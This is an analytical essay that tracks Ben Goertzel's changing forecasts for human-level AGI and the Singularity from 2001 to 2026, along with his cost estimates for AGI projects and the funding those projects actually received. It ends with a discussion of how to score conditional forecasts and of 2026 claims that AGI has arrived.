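# Ben Goertzel's ten-year AGI forecasts and his case for large-scale funding

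## What did Ben Goertzel predict, and when?

Ben Goertzel is an American artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur. For about twenty-five years he has said publicly that human-level machine intelligence could be a decade or less away, usually adding that someone would have to fund the work. The best-known statement of this view is a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", and a book he published in 2014 has almost the same title. He has publicly given so many dates for the same event that his forecasts are useful for judging how far to trust researchers who predict the success of their own field.

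Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University and held university posts in the United States, New Zealand and Australia between 1989 and 1997, according to the *Speakers* page of a 2006 conference. In 1997 he and a group of friends founded Webmind, a company that aimed to build a thinking machine. Its AI team peaked at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents, Goertzel wrote in *Webmind* (2001). Cobb (2008), the host of a futurist podcast, put the whole company at 120 employees. After Webmind closed in 2001, Goertzel turned to Novamente, which was both a company and an AI design. OpenCog, an open-source software project, followed in 2008. He called the AI design meant to run on it OpenCogPrime, and later CogPrime. Cobb (2008) also listed him as Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.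 He has since founded SingularityNET, which distributes AI over blockchains, and his team is now building a system called Hyperon.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. The Singularity is a hypothesised period of very rapid change caused by AI smarter than humans, and a "positive" Singularity is one that turns out well. A conditional forecast has the form "if someone does X, Y will follow within N years", with no definite prediction about what happens if nobody does X. A forecast's horizon is the number of years from when it is made to the predicted date.

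### The forecasts, 2001 to 2010

Goertzel made the earliest forecast in this record in April 2001, weeks after Webmind closed. He wrote that the core of his team was looking for money to continue. If they found it, he believed they could finish a first version of the Webmind program within 9 to 24 months, "depending on various factors". This version would converse in simple English, learn people's preferences, report on its own state, and predict economic and political data from the news. He expected it to be less intelligent than people overall, but better than them in many particular domains.

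Goertzel wrote that within a couple of years of the first release there "may be" a version competitive with humans in overall intelligence. Added together, his intervals imply a date between early 2004 and the spring of 2005 for that version. He wrote that a dramatically smarter one would "probably" follow a few years later, using the stronger word for the larger and more distant claim.

Goertzel gave the ten-year talk in 2006 at TransVision, a conference affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association. In an essay he wrote in 2010, he dates the talk to both 2006 and 2007, but 2006 is correct. TransVision06 (2006) places the meeting at the University of Helsinki on 17 to 19 August 2006, and the organisers' *Speakers* page includes him. The 2007 date probably comes from his giving the talk again at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The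 *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives his title there as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". The change from ten years to nine makes sense only if he was counting from 2006.

Between those two appearances, Goertzel (2007) gave different estimates in a published talk, *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, which compared two routes to general intelligence. He guessed that emulating the human brain would take until around 2040 because neuroscientists understood so little of higher cognition. He thought computer science could get there much sooner, and proposed 2020 as a date by which powerful AGI could "quite possibly" exist, given a concerted funding effort. He held that date loosely, saying he had drawn it "not quite out of a hat" and that it had a nice ring to it. He said his own Novamente project might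 do it in five years, "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

According to the same talk, Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001, the programmers had implemented perhaps 40 percent of it, and three people had recently begun to work on it full time. The team was teaching a software agent in a simulated world to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. The five-year figure therefore assumed much faster progress as well as funding.

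In a 2008 online discussion, Goertzel judged it reasonably likely that the OpenCogPrime design could produce human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years. He said he wasn't certain and had neither a mathematical proof that the design would work nor a rigorous calculation behind the time estimate. As far as he could recall, every projection he had made about his own work had assumed adequate funding, though he thought volunteers might conceivably reach the goal with none, by a particularly difficult path. He added that he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, which would extend the upper end to 50 years, but that a factor of ten would give him pause.

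Goertzel returned to his ten-year forecast at the Singularity Summit of 2009, held on 3 and 4 October according to his own list of talks. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live, wrote that he recalled his 2006 talk on the forecast and remarked that he had seven years left. The reporter noted the caveat that the forecast had been ten years only "if we really tried".

A year later, in an October 2010 blog post, Goertzel set a nearer and smaller goal, an "AGI toddler", meaning a virtual or robotic agent with the general abilities of a small child. He bet that a funded team of about 33 people could build one in five years, though he said it might take three, or seven to eight. The 2010 essay mentioned above, which became the title piece of the 2014 book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, returned to the larger goal and set a new ten-year timeline, ending in 2020. The book's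 title could therefore mislead someone who read it in 2014, when 2020 was only six years away.

### From 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Goertzel no longer made his forecast conditional on funding. At a conference on human-level AI in Prague, he argued that the field already had the core algorithms it needed and only had to connect them differently. "I believe we are less than ten years from creating human-level AI," he said, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). In a poll of attendees by the AI company GoodAI and Goertzel's own organisation, SingularityNET, 37 percent expected human-level AI within ten years. In a closing round of guesses, he named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and promised to delay the event until then for the sake of the party. The reporter warned readers not to take these guesses seriously.

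In early 2024, Goertzel spoke at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama. Al-Sibai, in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, quotes him as finding it "quite plausible" that human-level AGI would come within three to eight years, with 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. The article has no visible date, but a blogger discussed the forecast on 7 March 2024 in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). In an undated interview with TechRadar, Goertzel narrowed the range to three to five years and compared it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, published in 2005.

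In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess for the breakthrough and called its arrival during 2026 "possible, not probable". By June, he had moved his estimate to 2029. He gave that date in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, and said the breakthrough might come in 2027 or slip to 2032.

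| Forecast made | What was to arrive | Horizon | Date implied | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | First version of Webmind | 9–24 months | 2002–03 | Funding for the remaining team | "We believe" |
| April 2001 | Version competitive with humans | About 3–4 years | 2004–05 | The same | "May be" |
| August 2006 | Positive Singularity | 10 years | 2016 | "If we really, really try" | Possible, given the effort |
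| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI, by computer science | About 13 years | 2020 | Concerted funding | "Quite possibly" |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente | 5 years | About 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right | "Could happen" |
| 2007 (Summit) | Positive Singularity | 9 years | 2016 | As in 2006 | As in 2006 |
| 2008 | Human-level AGI from OpenCogPrime | 3–10 years | 2011–18 | Adequate funding | Reasonably likely, no certitude |
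| October 2009 | Positive Singularity | 7 years | 2016 | As in 2006 | A passing remark |
| October 2010 | AGI toddler | 5 years (range 3–8) | About 2015 | A funded team of about 33 | A bet |
| 2010 essay, in the 2014 book | Singularity | 10 years | 2020 | Really trying | Not sure it is possible |
| 2018 | Human-level AI | Under 10 years | Before 2028 | None stated | "I believe" |
| Early 2024 | Human-level AGI | 3–8 years | 2027–32, likeliest 2029–30 | None stated | "Quite plausible" |
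| January 2026 | Human-level AGI | 1–2 years | 2027–28 | None stated | "Best guess" |
| By June 2026 | Human-level AGI | About 3 years | 2029 (range 2027–32) | None stated | A good estimate, with a margin |

### How the deadline moved

From 2006 to 2009 Goertzel kept 2016 as his end date, and the number of years remaining in his forecast fell from ten to nine to seven. In 2010, with six years left, he started a new ten-year forecast ending in 2020. In early 2007 he had already predicted powerful AGI by 2020, while also predicting a Singularity by 2016. Those two dates are hard to reconcile, because the Singularity is supposed to come after AGI. The most charitable reading is that 2016 assumed an all-out effort and 2020 assumed one that was merely well funded.

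Between 2001 and 2018, the latest date Goertzel implied for human-level AGI moved from 2005 to 2028, a slip of 23 years in 17 years. Between 2018 and 2026 his forecast hardly moved. In 2018 he predicted human-level AGI in "less than ten years", which means before 2028, and his central estimate in 2026 is 2029. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an outer limit and the second a midpoint. Still, if he had kept predicting AGI in ten years, his estimate would now be 2036.

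Goertzel's recollection of his early forecasts differs somewhat from what he said at the time. In the debate with Shapira, he recalled agreeing with Kurzweil about 2029 when Kurzweil published the date, but each of his statements from 2006 to 2010 in the table names an earlier year. Both could be true if he expected AGI in 2029 in the ordinary course of things and thought enough funding could bring it sooner. His early statements give only the dates that depended on funding.

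### Toddler, human-level AGI, Singularity

The column of what was to arrive lists three different things that are easily confused. An AGI toddler is well below an adult human in ability, as was the first Webmind of the 2001 forecast. Human-level AGI matches people in all areas. The Singularity requires AI to pass human level and then transform the world. Predicting a Singularity for 2016 was therefore bolder than predicting human-level AGI for that year would have been, and the toddler predicted for 2010 was the most modest target of the three.

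Goertzel moves freely between dates for AGI and dates for the Singularity, partly because he expects the gaps between stages to be short. In 2010 he thought that getting from a toddler-level system to something far more capable might not take very much longer. In 2001 and again in 2024, he allowed a few years for the step from human-level to superhuman AI. By 2026 he had cut this to between six and twelve months, because he thought a human-level AGI could rewrite its own inefficient software. He told Shapira he would expect it even sooner, except that such a system might be cautious about altering itself.

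The difference between human-level AGI and what might follow it matters when checking Goertzel's predictions, but it has been lost more than once. When Shapira asked about the ten-year talk, Goertzel remembered the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". The 2006 and 2007 titles referred to a positive Singularity, which is a much bigger claim than human-level AGI. The headline on Al-Sibai's article says superintelligence will arrive by 2027, but Goertzel had given 2027 as an early possibility for human-level AGI, with superintelligence to follow.

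### Hedges and confident lines

Goertzel gave no numerical probability for any of the statements in the table, so his confidence has to be inferred from his wording, which is mixed. In the 2010 essay he wrote, "Am I sure it's possible? Of course not." In his early 2007 talk, he admitted that "maybe the designs we think of will fail" within a few lines of stating his five-year hope for Novamente. In Panama he told the audience that nobody had solid knowledge of when AGI would come.

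Goertzel was more confident in other statements. In 2001 he called the translation of mental structures into software "crystal clear", and in the October 2010 blog post he said he sincerely believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine. He added that he could be wrong or deluding himself, but that he had examined himself for wishful thinking and did not believe he was. Most of his hedging concerns timing, while most of his confidence concerns the design. His dates circulated more widely than his designs, though he was least sure of the dates. In 2007 he said that it is a lot easier to predict what will happen than when.

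## What was the argument, and how much money did he say it would take?

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel avoided the difficulty of predicting a date by treating ten years as a goal. He asked how soon people could bring about a positive Singularity if they made it a priority, whereas forecasters usually extrapolate from trends. He used two stories to make the question seem sensible.

One story is about George Dantzig, who as a graduate student at Berkeley in 1939 came late to a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard. He solved them thinking they were homework, and only later learned that they were well-known unsolved problems. The other is about the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, whose scientists believed that a bomb was possible and that they needed it urgently. Dantzig and the bomb's builders did something very hard partly because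 they assumed they could. Both examples are successes, though, and many people have been just as confident about a problem and failed. The stories make it believable that confidence helps, but they give no reason to expect AGI in ten years rather than thirty.

Goertzel argued that progress in AI depends more on thought than on laboratory work, so a good team with ordinary equipment could move quickly. In his October 2010 blog post he added that existing computers were powerful enough for a human-level thinking machine. In early 2007 he had explained that his team trained its software agent in a simulated world, built on an open-source video game engine, largely because a simulation cost less than a robot and suited a scattered team. The claim that ordinary equipment would be enough now looks weak, since the most capable AI systems of the 2020s required enormous spending on computing.

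Goertzel also explained why researchers should not simply copy the brain, though he conceded in the 2007 talk that copying was the safer route. If scientists mapped what the brain does and reproduced it in a machine, the machine should think. If the brain turned out to rely on quantum effects, engineers could build a quantum computer. But he expected the necessary neuroscience to take until about 2040. Designing a mind with the methods of computer science was riskier, because the designers might not be clever enough, but they could start at once.

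Goertzel also thought that hardly anyone had tried to solve the problem directly. In early 2007 he pointed out that mainstream AI conferences had offered no workshops or special sessions on general intelligence five years earlier. Novamente had used parts of its software in consulting work for the US National Institutes of Health and for Army intelligence, which needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns and analysing language. Goertzel said none of its customers wanted to pay for the long job of building a system that could understand itself. If so few people had tried, the lack of success so far was only weak evidence that general intelligence was out of reach.

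*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) calls human-level AI a core goal of the field since its beginning. A less flattering explanation for its neglect is that early researchers promised it and did not deliver, and later ones learned to avoid the subject. In an article that was circulating by April 2008, Goertzel said he believed Novamente could reach AGI, then remarked that such claims had helped to make AGI unfashionable.

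He concluded from these premises that funding the right teams could bring a Singularity within a decade. Kurzweil had forecast 2045 by extrapolating trends in computing and other technologies. Goertzel reconciled the two dates by treating 2045 as an estimate for research continuing much as before, and his own date as a target for people who decided to move faster. If nobody does, the lack of a Singularity by 2020 cannot prove Goertzel wrong, though Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 could still turn out to be wrong.

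### The price tags

Goertzel estimated the cost at least twice. In the 2008 online discussion, he wrote that "Manhattan Project level funding would not be required", and he thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample. He added that, with great care and not too much bad luck, the project might go at full speed on as little as $1.5 million a year and achieve "amazing results" in as little as three years.

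Goertzel gave the $100 million as the cost of finding out, with reasonable certainty, whether his OpenCogPrime design was adequate for human-level AGI, and the answer might have been no. Amazing results after three years could also fall well short of a finished AGI.

The October 2010 blog post has a detailed budget. Goertzel wanted about ten AI programmers, five more to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation would bring the team to 30. He then added himself, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager. At an average of $130,000 per person, including overheads, 33 people would cost about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would bring this to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years.

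That estimate assumed an American city with moderate housing costs. He thought Silicon Valley would push the total to $35 million, while moving to a country such as Brazil or China would roughly halve it. He didn't expect a larger saving because he would still have to pay Americans who moved there enough to cover their expenses at home. He thought using more local staff for some of the roles could lower the total to $10 million.

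| Year of estimate | What the money was for | Per year | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Testing whether OpenCogPrime was adequate for human-level AGI | $10 million | 10 | $100 million |
| 2008 | "Amazing results", with care and some luck | $1.5 million | 3 | $4.5 million |
| 2010 | AGI toddler, moderately priced US city | $5 million | 5 | $25 million |
| 2010 | The same, in Silicon Valley | $7 million | 5 | $35 million |
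| 2010 | The same, in a cheaper country | $2.6 million | 5 | $13 million |
| 2010 | The same, with more local staff | $2 million | 5 | $10 million |

Goertzel called this the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and thought massively more money might speed things up. The arithmetic is sound, but the five-year figure is doubtful, since he gave a range of three to eight years. At $5 million a year, a toddler-level system would cost $15 million to $40 million. He did not estimate the cost of getting from there to adult-level ability.

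His own history gave some reason to doubt the estimate. By the same post's count, Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. That was more people than he was now asking for, and the team had not produced anything like a toddler. Goertzel answered that the earlier work had taught his group what to avoid, and that he had since had years to refine the design.

He also wrote in 2010 that his colleagues had implemented maybe 40 percent of CogPrime, the same figure he had given for Novamente in early 2007. The two designs were similar but not identical, so the figures do not prove that the work had stood still. He explained that the programmers had mostly built what paying projects needed. He warned that 40 percent of a brain does not give 40 percent of its function, and he said that several of the remaining problems were each hard enough for a PhD thesis. He trusted his experience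 to tell solvable problems of that size from hopeless ones, but a headcount is not enough to estimate how long they will take.

Goertzel wrote that he had spoken to a fair number of people with this kind of money, and that many of them liked the project and would have funded it if they had been confident it would succeed. But an AI expert at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Many people considered Kurzweil a radical optimist, and even an investor who trusted his date of 2029 might not start to worry until about 2025. Goertzel had just finished a 900-page book on his design, but he admitted that it was too long for a donor to read and contained no conclusive proof.

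Goertzel thought he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that people would take AGI as seriously as they took space flight after the Soviet Union launched its satellite in 1957. He saw that this was circular, because he needed money to build the demonstration that would attract funding.

### How far the Manhattan comparison holds

By April 2007, Goertzel had publicly claimed that an effort in the style of the Manhattan Project could produce general AI in less than a decade, according to Futurismic's short blog item *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007). Its writer added that Goertzel, as the head of an AI company, probably had a vested interest in the claim. The item's source was probably the article in which Goertzel admitted that such claims had damaged the field, since both mention his early love of science fiction.

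The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or well over $30 billion in today's money. The Apollo Moon programme cost about $25 billion, or well over $150 billion today. Goertzel's $25 million figure from 2010 would be a little under $40 million now, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Even the $100 million he called ample in 2008 would be only about half of one percent of that cost.

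Goertzel wrote in 2010 that AGI enthusiasts often asked him whether fast progress would take a full "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller, and that his answer had hardly changed in five years. He therefore already had a few dozen people in mind, rather than a larger project, at about the time he was giving the ten-year talk. He wanted the Manhattan Project's urgency and belief in success, but not its scale.

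The analogy is weaker on the science. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by the time the United States committed to building a bomb, they understood the chain reaction well enough to estimate how much material it would take. Most of the money then went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Apollo's engineers likewise had working rockets and the laws of motion. Both projects could use more money to build factories and run tests, and managers could draw up a schedule. AGI researchers had no agreed theory of what general intelligence is or how to produce it, so nobody knew what to build with the money.

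Goertzel replied that funders should back many rival teams, since he thought more than one design could work. In the article circulating by April 2008, he compared AGI to flight, which people had achieved with helicopters, propeller planes, jets and rockets. He expected that if Novamente did not get there soon enough, someone else would by a related method. The bomb project had hedged similarly by pursuing several methods of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium. At his price of $5 million a year per team, funding a hundred teams for ten years would cost $5 billion in 2010 money, far less than the bomb project.

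This is a good reply to the objection that Goertzel might have the wrong design, but it gives less support to his ten-year forecast. The rival methods of the 1940s all aimed to produce materials whose properties physicists could measure, whereas a hundred AGI teams might all lack the same idea. Funding more teams raises the chance that one will find it, but nobody can say by when.

The other half of the analogy was urgency, and some readers of the 2010 blog post objected that the project should not be funded. One was glad that Goertzel lacked money, because nobody had solved the "Friendly AI" problem of ensuring that a self-improving AI would be good for people. Another argued that developers had to get the first AGI exactly right or lose the future. Goertzel answered that he had never seen a rigorous argument for this, and that theory was unlikely to solve the problem without experiments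 on real systems. He wanted to hurry because he suspected that some other technology would ruin humanity first unless a beneficial "AGI Nanny" watched over it, but his argument for this was no more rigorous than his critics' arguments.

### What other AGI researchers thought about money

In March 2009 Goertzel asked 21 participants at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington, whether money would bring AGI sooner. He ran the survey with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, gave the highlights before the full paper appeared. Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

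Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, which means conversing well enough to be taken for a human; solving problems as well as a third-grader; doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize; and going beyond human level. For each milestone, they gave a best estimate and the dates by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent chance of reaching it. They then considered how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

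*AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary of the results by the research group AI Impacts, gives median dates for passing a Turing test of 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. When some respondents asked which Turing test the question meant, the surveyors steered them towards an hour-long version, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through trickery. Imagining the extra funding changed respondents' predictions by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some people considered $1 billion rather than $100 billion, which makes the result harder to interpret, though even the smaller sum was far more than Goertzel had asked for.

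The median respondent thus saw a one-in-ten chance that a machine could pass as human in conversation by 2020, the end of Goertzel's second ten-year timeline. That ability falls well short of a Singularity. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers do. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers that Goertzel and colleagues cite for comparison, 41 percent thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said "never".

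The respondents' reasons for doubting the value of money are directly relevant to the Manhattan comparison. Many thought progress would depend on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and many feared that funders would choose badly. Several expected massive funding to slow the field by drawing scholars into administration and making money. One predicted that it would corrupt the field and suppress dissent. Another thought AGI needed tools built on earlier tools, which would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded government programme of the 1980s, as a past failure of betting on a single approach.

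Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have been among the first to benefit from more money. This is a fair point, and it gives their doubts more weight than a request for funds would have had. Goertzel also deserves credit for publishing a result so awkward for the ten-year argument.

The doubts apply more to a giant programme than to a team of 33. Several respondents recommended modest sums for a variety of groups, much as Goertzel did when he called for rival teams. A majority also favoured designs that combine several techniques, as CogPrime does. But Baum and colleagues report scepticism about massive funding in general, and especially about concentrating it in a few approaches. The 2010 budget was for only one approach.

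The small shift in dates is harder for Goertzel to explain. His ten-year forecast assumed that lack of money was holding AGI back, yet most of his fellow specialists did not expect $100 billion a year to make much difference. He could answer that they were imagining the money being spent badly, and that a small sum given to the right people would do more. But a funder would then have to know who the right people were, and the survey was little help because no specific technique had strong support from more than a few of the 21.

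## Were the conditions met, and how do the forecasts score?

Webmind is the only early project that Goertzel has called well funded, though he said in the 2008 discussion that it was well funded only briefly. He writes in his CV that he helped raise $21 million for it from private investors and venture capital firms. By April 2001 the company had spent the money and had large debts. Goertzel (2001) told the story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* a week after the company closed.

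He had begun programming in April 1997, based on a theory that a mind is a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. He learned from early experiments that a smart system would need billions of these agents, and that spreading the software over many computers was a large job. In 1999 separate modules for reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and "we thought we were almost there". Then the code began to break down because it was so complex, and he had the company's Brazilian office rewrite the core from scratch.

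By the end of 2000, Goertzel believed the engineering was basically done and his team could start teaching the program, much as people teach a child. "Again, we were almost there," he wrote. But version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and its slowness kept the team from running enough experiments to tune them. The program had grown to over 750,000 lines of Java. One engineer then rewrote the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, which gave Goertzel "a whole new burst of optimism".

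Goertzel judged the thinking machine to be three-quarters finished. If that much had taken four years, the last quarter would take 16 months at the same pace, which is within the 9 to 24 months he forecast that April. But the remaining work included making the program fast enough to teach and finding out whether it could learn, and nobody knew how long that would take.

Most of the mistakes he named were commercial. The company had marketed its products poorly, had been slow to charge customers for help using them, and had never turned enough of the AI code into products. He also regretted hiring so many isolated people around the world. He conceded that machine intelligence was taking longer than he had projected, and that he had started without experience of large-scale software engineering. Still, he did not think the research could have gone faster, because researchers have to explore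 dead ends to identify them. This is a fair description of research, but that uncertainty is also a good reason to distrust a forecast given in months.

Goertzel wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, and he thought the company would have survived if one investor had not pulled out at the last minute. He may be right on both points, but his essay also mentions Cyc, a project that had been encoding common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984. Cyc had been funded for 17 years and, in his opinion, had little to show for it.

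### What the later projects received

Nobody funded the work that the April 2001 forecast depended on. A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians continued it without pay, many of them while holding other jobs.

Novamente's income came mainly from consulting. Goertzel's CV lists a team that included 15 programmers and scientists, and more than 20 contracts for products including virtual pets and a website that analyzed the sentiment of financial news. The CV also lists two grants from this period specifically for AGI research, one of $100,000 from the financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2001 and one for 2008 to 2010, of unstated size, from a company called Enhanced Education.

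OpenCog did somewhat better. Between 2010 and 2016, three Hong Kong government grants paid six or seven programmers at a time to apply it to video game characters, toy robots and conversation. That came to roughly 34 programmer-years, about a fifth of the 165 person-years (33 people over five years) that Goertzel had asked for in the 2010 plan for an AGI toddler. The programmers had to work on the products named in the grants, and they did not produce an AGI toddler.

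Lack of money became a weaker explanation in December 2017, when SingularityNET sold $36 million of digital tokens in about a minute. Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever?* reports that investors had registered interest in buying $361 million, ten times what the organisation chose to accept. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The sum was larger than his $25 million budget for the toddler, even after adjusting that budget for inflation.

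However, SingularityNET was a marketplace for AI services, and Goertzel told Shapira that it had largely focused on decentralised infrastructure. He wanted a future AGI to run on a worldwide network of machines that no government or company could control, but building that network is a different project from building the AGI.

In 2024 SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in AGI, half of it for a first phase of computing hardware, according to Data Center Dynamics. The same year it joined two other blockchain projects in the ASI Alliance, though one of them, Ocean Protocol, left in October 2025, according to Hayes's *Beyond the Token Merger*. When Goertzel debated Shapira, the alliance's tokens had a market value of $541 million. That figure was what traders thought all the tokens were worth, not a research budget, although Goertzel said the project could pay developers from a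 reserve of tokens.

In November 2025 the ASI Alliance released the first alpha version of Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, for developers to experiment with. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that his team had spent three years building infrastructure to run Hyperon at large scale, and that it "now basically works". The next job was to rebuild about two decades of AGI prototypes on top of it. He had described a similar position at the end of 2000, with the engineering nearly ready and the ideas still to be tested.

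Goertzel also sought money again in about May 2026. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he appealed for investors, researchers and managers to join a new organisation, OpenBGI. He wrote that he believed he knew how to build a human-level AGI, and that it might emerge in 12 to 18 months or could easily take 36 to 48.

### How to score a forecast with a condition attached

If a forecast depends on funding that never comes, it is void, neither right nor wrong. A forecaster who attaches a demanding condition can therefore go decades without making an error. A vague condition also makes it harder to show that a forecast was wrong. Nobody can say what would have counted as "really, really" trying, whereas the 2010 toddler bet specified a team and a budget.

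A conditional forecast can also sound much bolder than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years if someone funds it and a 1 percent chance if nobody does, and that the chance of funding is 5 percent. The overall chance is then:

0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345, or about 3.5 percent.

A forecaster could sincerely believe both the 50 percent and the 3.5 percent estimates. Someone who heard only "AGI in ten years" would probably remember the larger one. Goertzel seldom estimated how likely the funding was, although by 2006 he had spent five years failing to get it.

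Even when a project gets its funding, one failure is only weak evidence against a forecast. Suppose a forecaster says a project has a 50 percent chance of success, and an observer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 50 percent or 1 percent. After one funded failure, the observer should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the forecaster is right. After three independent failures, that would fall to about one in nine. Webmind is the clearest funded failure in Goertzel's record, so this calculation alone is not enough to discredit his forecasts.

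Goertzel's forecasts rest on three claims that can be judged separately: that money was the main obstacle, that his design would work, and that he could estimate how long the engineering would take. The third has the weakest support. At Webmind he twice thought the team was almost there while it still had the money to carry on, and both times it ran into large problems he had not foreseen.

The evidence on money is mixed. Goertzel's teams were usually small and busy with other people's products, so more money would surely have helped. But when Webmind had money, it ran into technical obstacles he had underestimated, and SingularityNET turned away most of the money it was offered. Nobody has completed a version of his design and tested it at the scale he thinks it needs, so it remains unproven after more than two decades.

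| Forecast | Condition | Did it hold? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001: first Webmind version in 9–24 months | Funding for the remaining team | No | Void |
| 2006: positive Singularity by 2016 | Really, really trying | No | Void |
| Early 2007: AGI from Novamente by about 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right | No | Void |
| Early 2007: powerful AGI by 2020 | Concerted funding | Partly, at other organisations | Void or wrong, depending on what "concerted" means |
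| 2008: human-level AGI from OpenCogPrime in 3–10 years | Adequate funding | Arguably, from December 2017 | Void, or open until the end of 2027 |
| October 2010: AGI toddler in 3–8 years | A funded team of about 33 | Arguably, from December 2017 | Void, or wrong |
| 2010 essay: Singularity by 2020 | Really trying | No | Void |
| 2018: human-level AI before 2028 | None | Not applicable | Open |
| 2024 and 2026: human-level AGI, most likely between 2027 and 2030 | None | Not applicable | Open |

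Goertzel's forecast of powerful AGI by 2020 is hard to score because it is unclear whether his funding condition was met. By 2020, DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both had AGI as their stated goal, and both had spent far more than the $10 million a year that he had called ample in 2008. If his condition was that somebody should fund AGI research properly, it was arguably met and the forecast was wrong. If he meant a national effort, or money for designs like his own, the condition was not met and the forecast is void.

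### Goertzel's own test

Goertzel said he would not change course if his 2008 estimate of 3 to 10 years proved wrong by a factor of five, but that an error by a factor of ten would make him seriously consider switching to brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a completely different AGI design.

Eighteen years have passed in calendar time, so the three-year lower end of his range is off by a factor of at least six and the ten-year upper end by at least 1.8. If human-level AGI arrives in 2029, as he now expects, those factors will be 7 and 2.1. Only the most optimistic part of the range is already off by more than a factor of five, and even the three-year figure would not be off by a factor of ten until 2038, so by his own standard he has had no reason to stop.

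He was estimating years of adequately funded work, though, which are much harder to count. He thought $1.5 million a year was the least that might be enough. The Hong Kong grants fell short of that, since seven programmers would have cost about $0.9 million a year even at the average American cost in his 2010 budget. The token sale was big enough for the ten years to start in December 2017. He would now have used nine of them if all that money had gone into his AGI design, but hardly any if very little of it did.

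A funder deciding whether to back Goertzel needs to know how many years of funded work AGI would take, since the count would begin with the funder's money. A government preparing for AGI needs a calendar date, so it must also guess whether anyone will fund the work. Counting only funded years is a flawed test of the forecaster, because the forecast can't be proved wrong if the project never gets funded.

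### When the money came

Very large sums did reach AI in the 2020s, but they went mostly to companies training neural networks, an approach Goertzel had played down in his 2010 essay. Neural networks learn by adjusting a huge number of connection strengths, called weights. The best known are large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. In his OpenBGI post, Goertzel puts the companies' commitments to buy computing power on "the hundred-billion-dollar scale". A single commitment of that size is about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, and a thousand times what he had called ample for testing OpenCogPrime.

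The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, examined OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come with no instructions, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It scored 97.6 percent on a test of extremely difficult mathematics and 72.6 percent on one of operating a computer. In ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, along with several other major results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

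Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September that AGI is already here, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society objected that neither had given a definition and that there is no generally accepted test. If Huang and Brockman are right, Goertzel's 2018 forecast of human-level AI within ten years has already come true, though by a different method from his.

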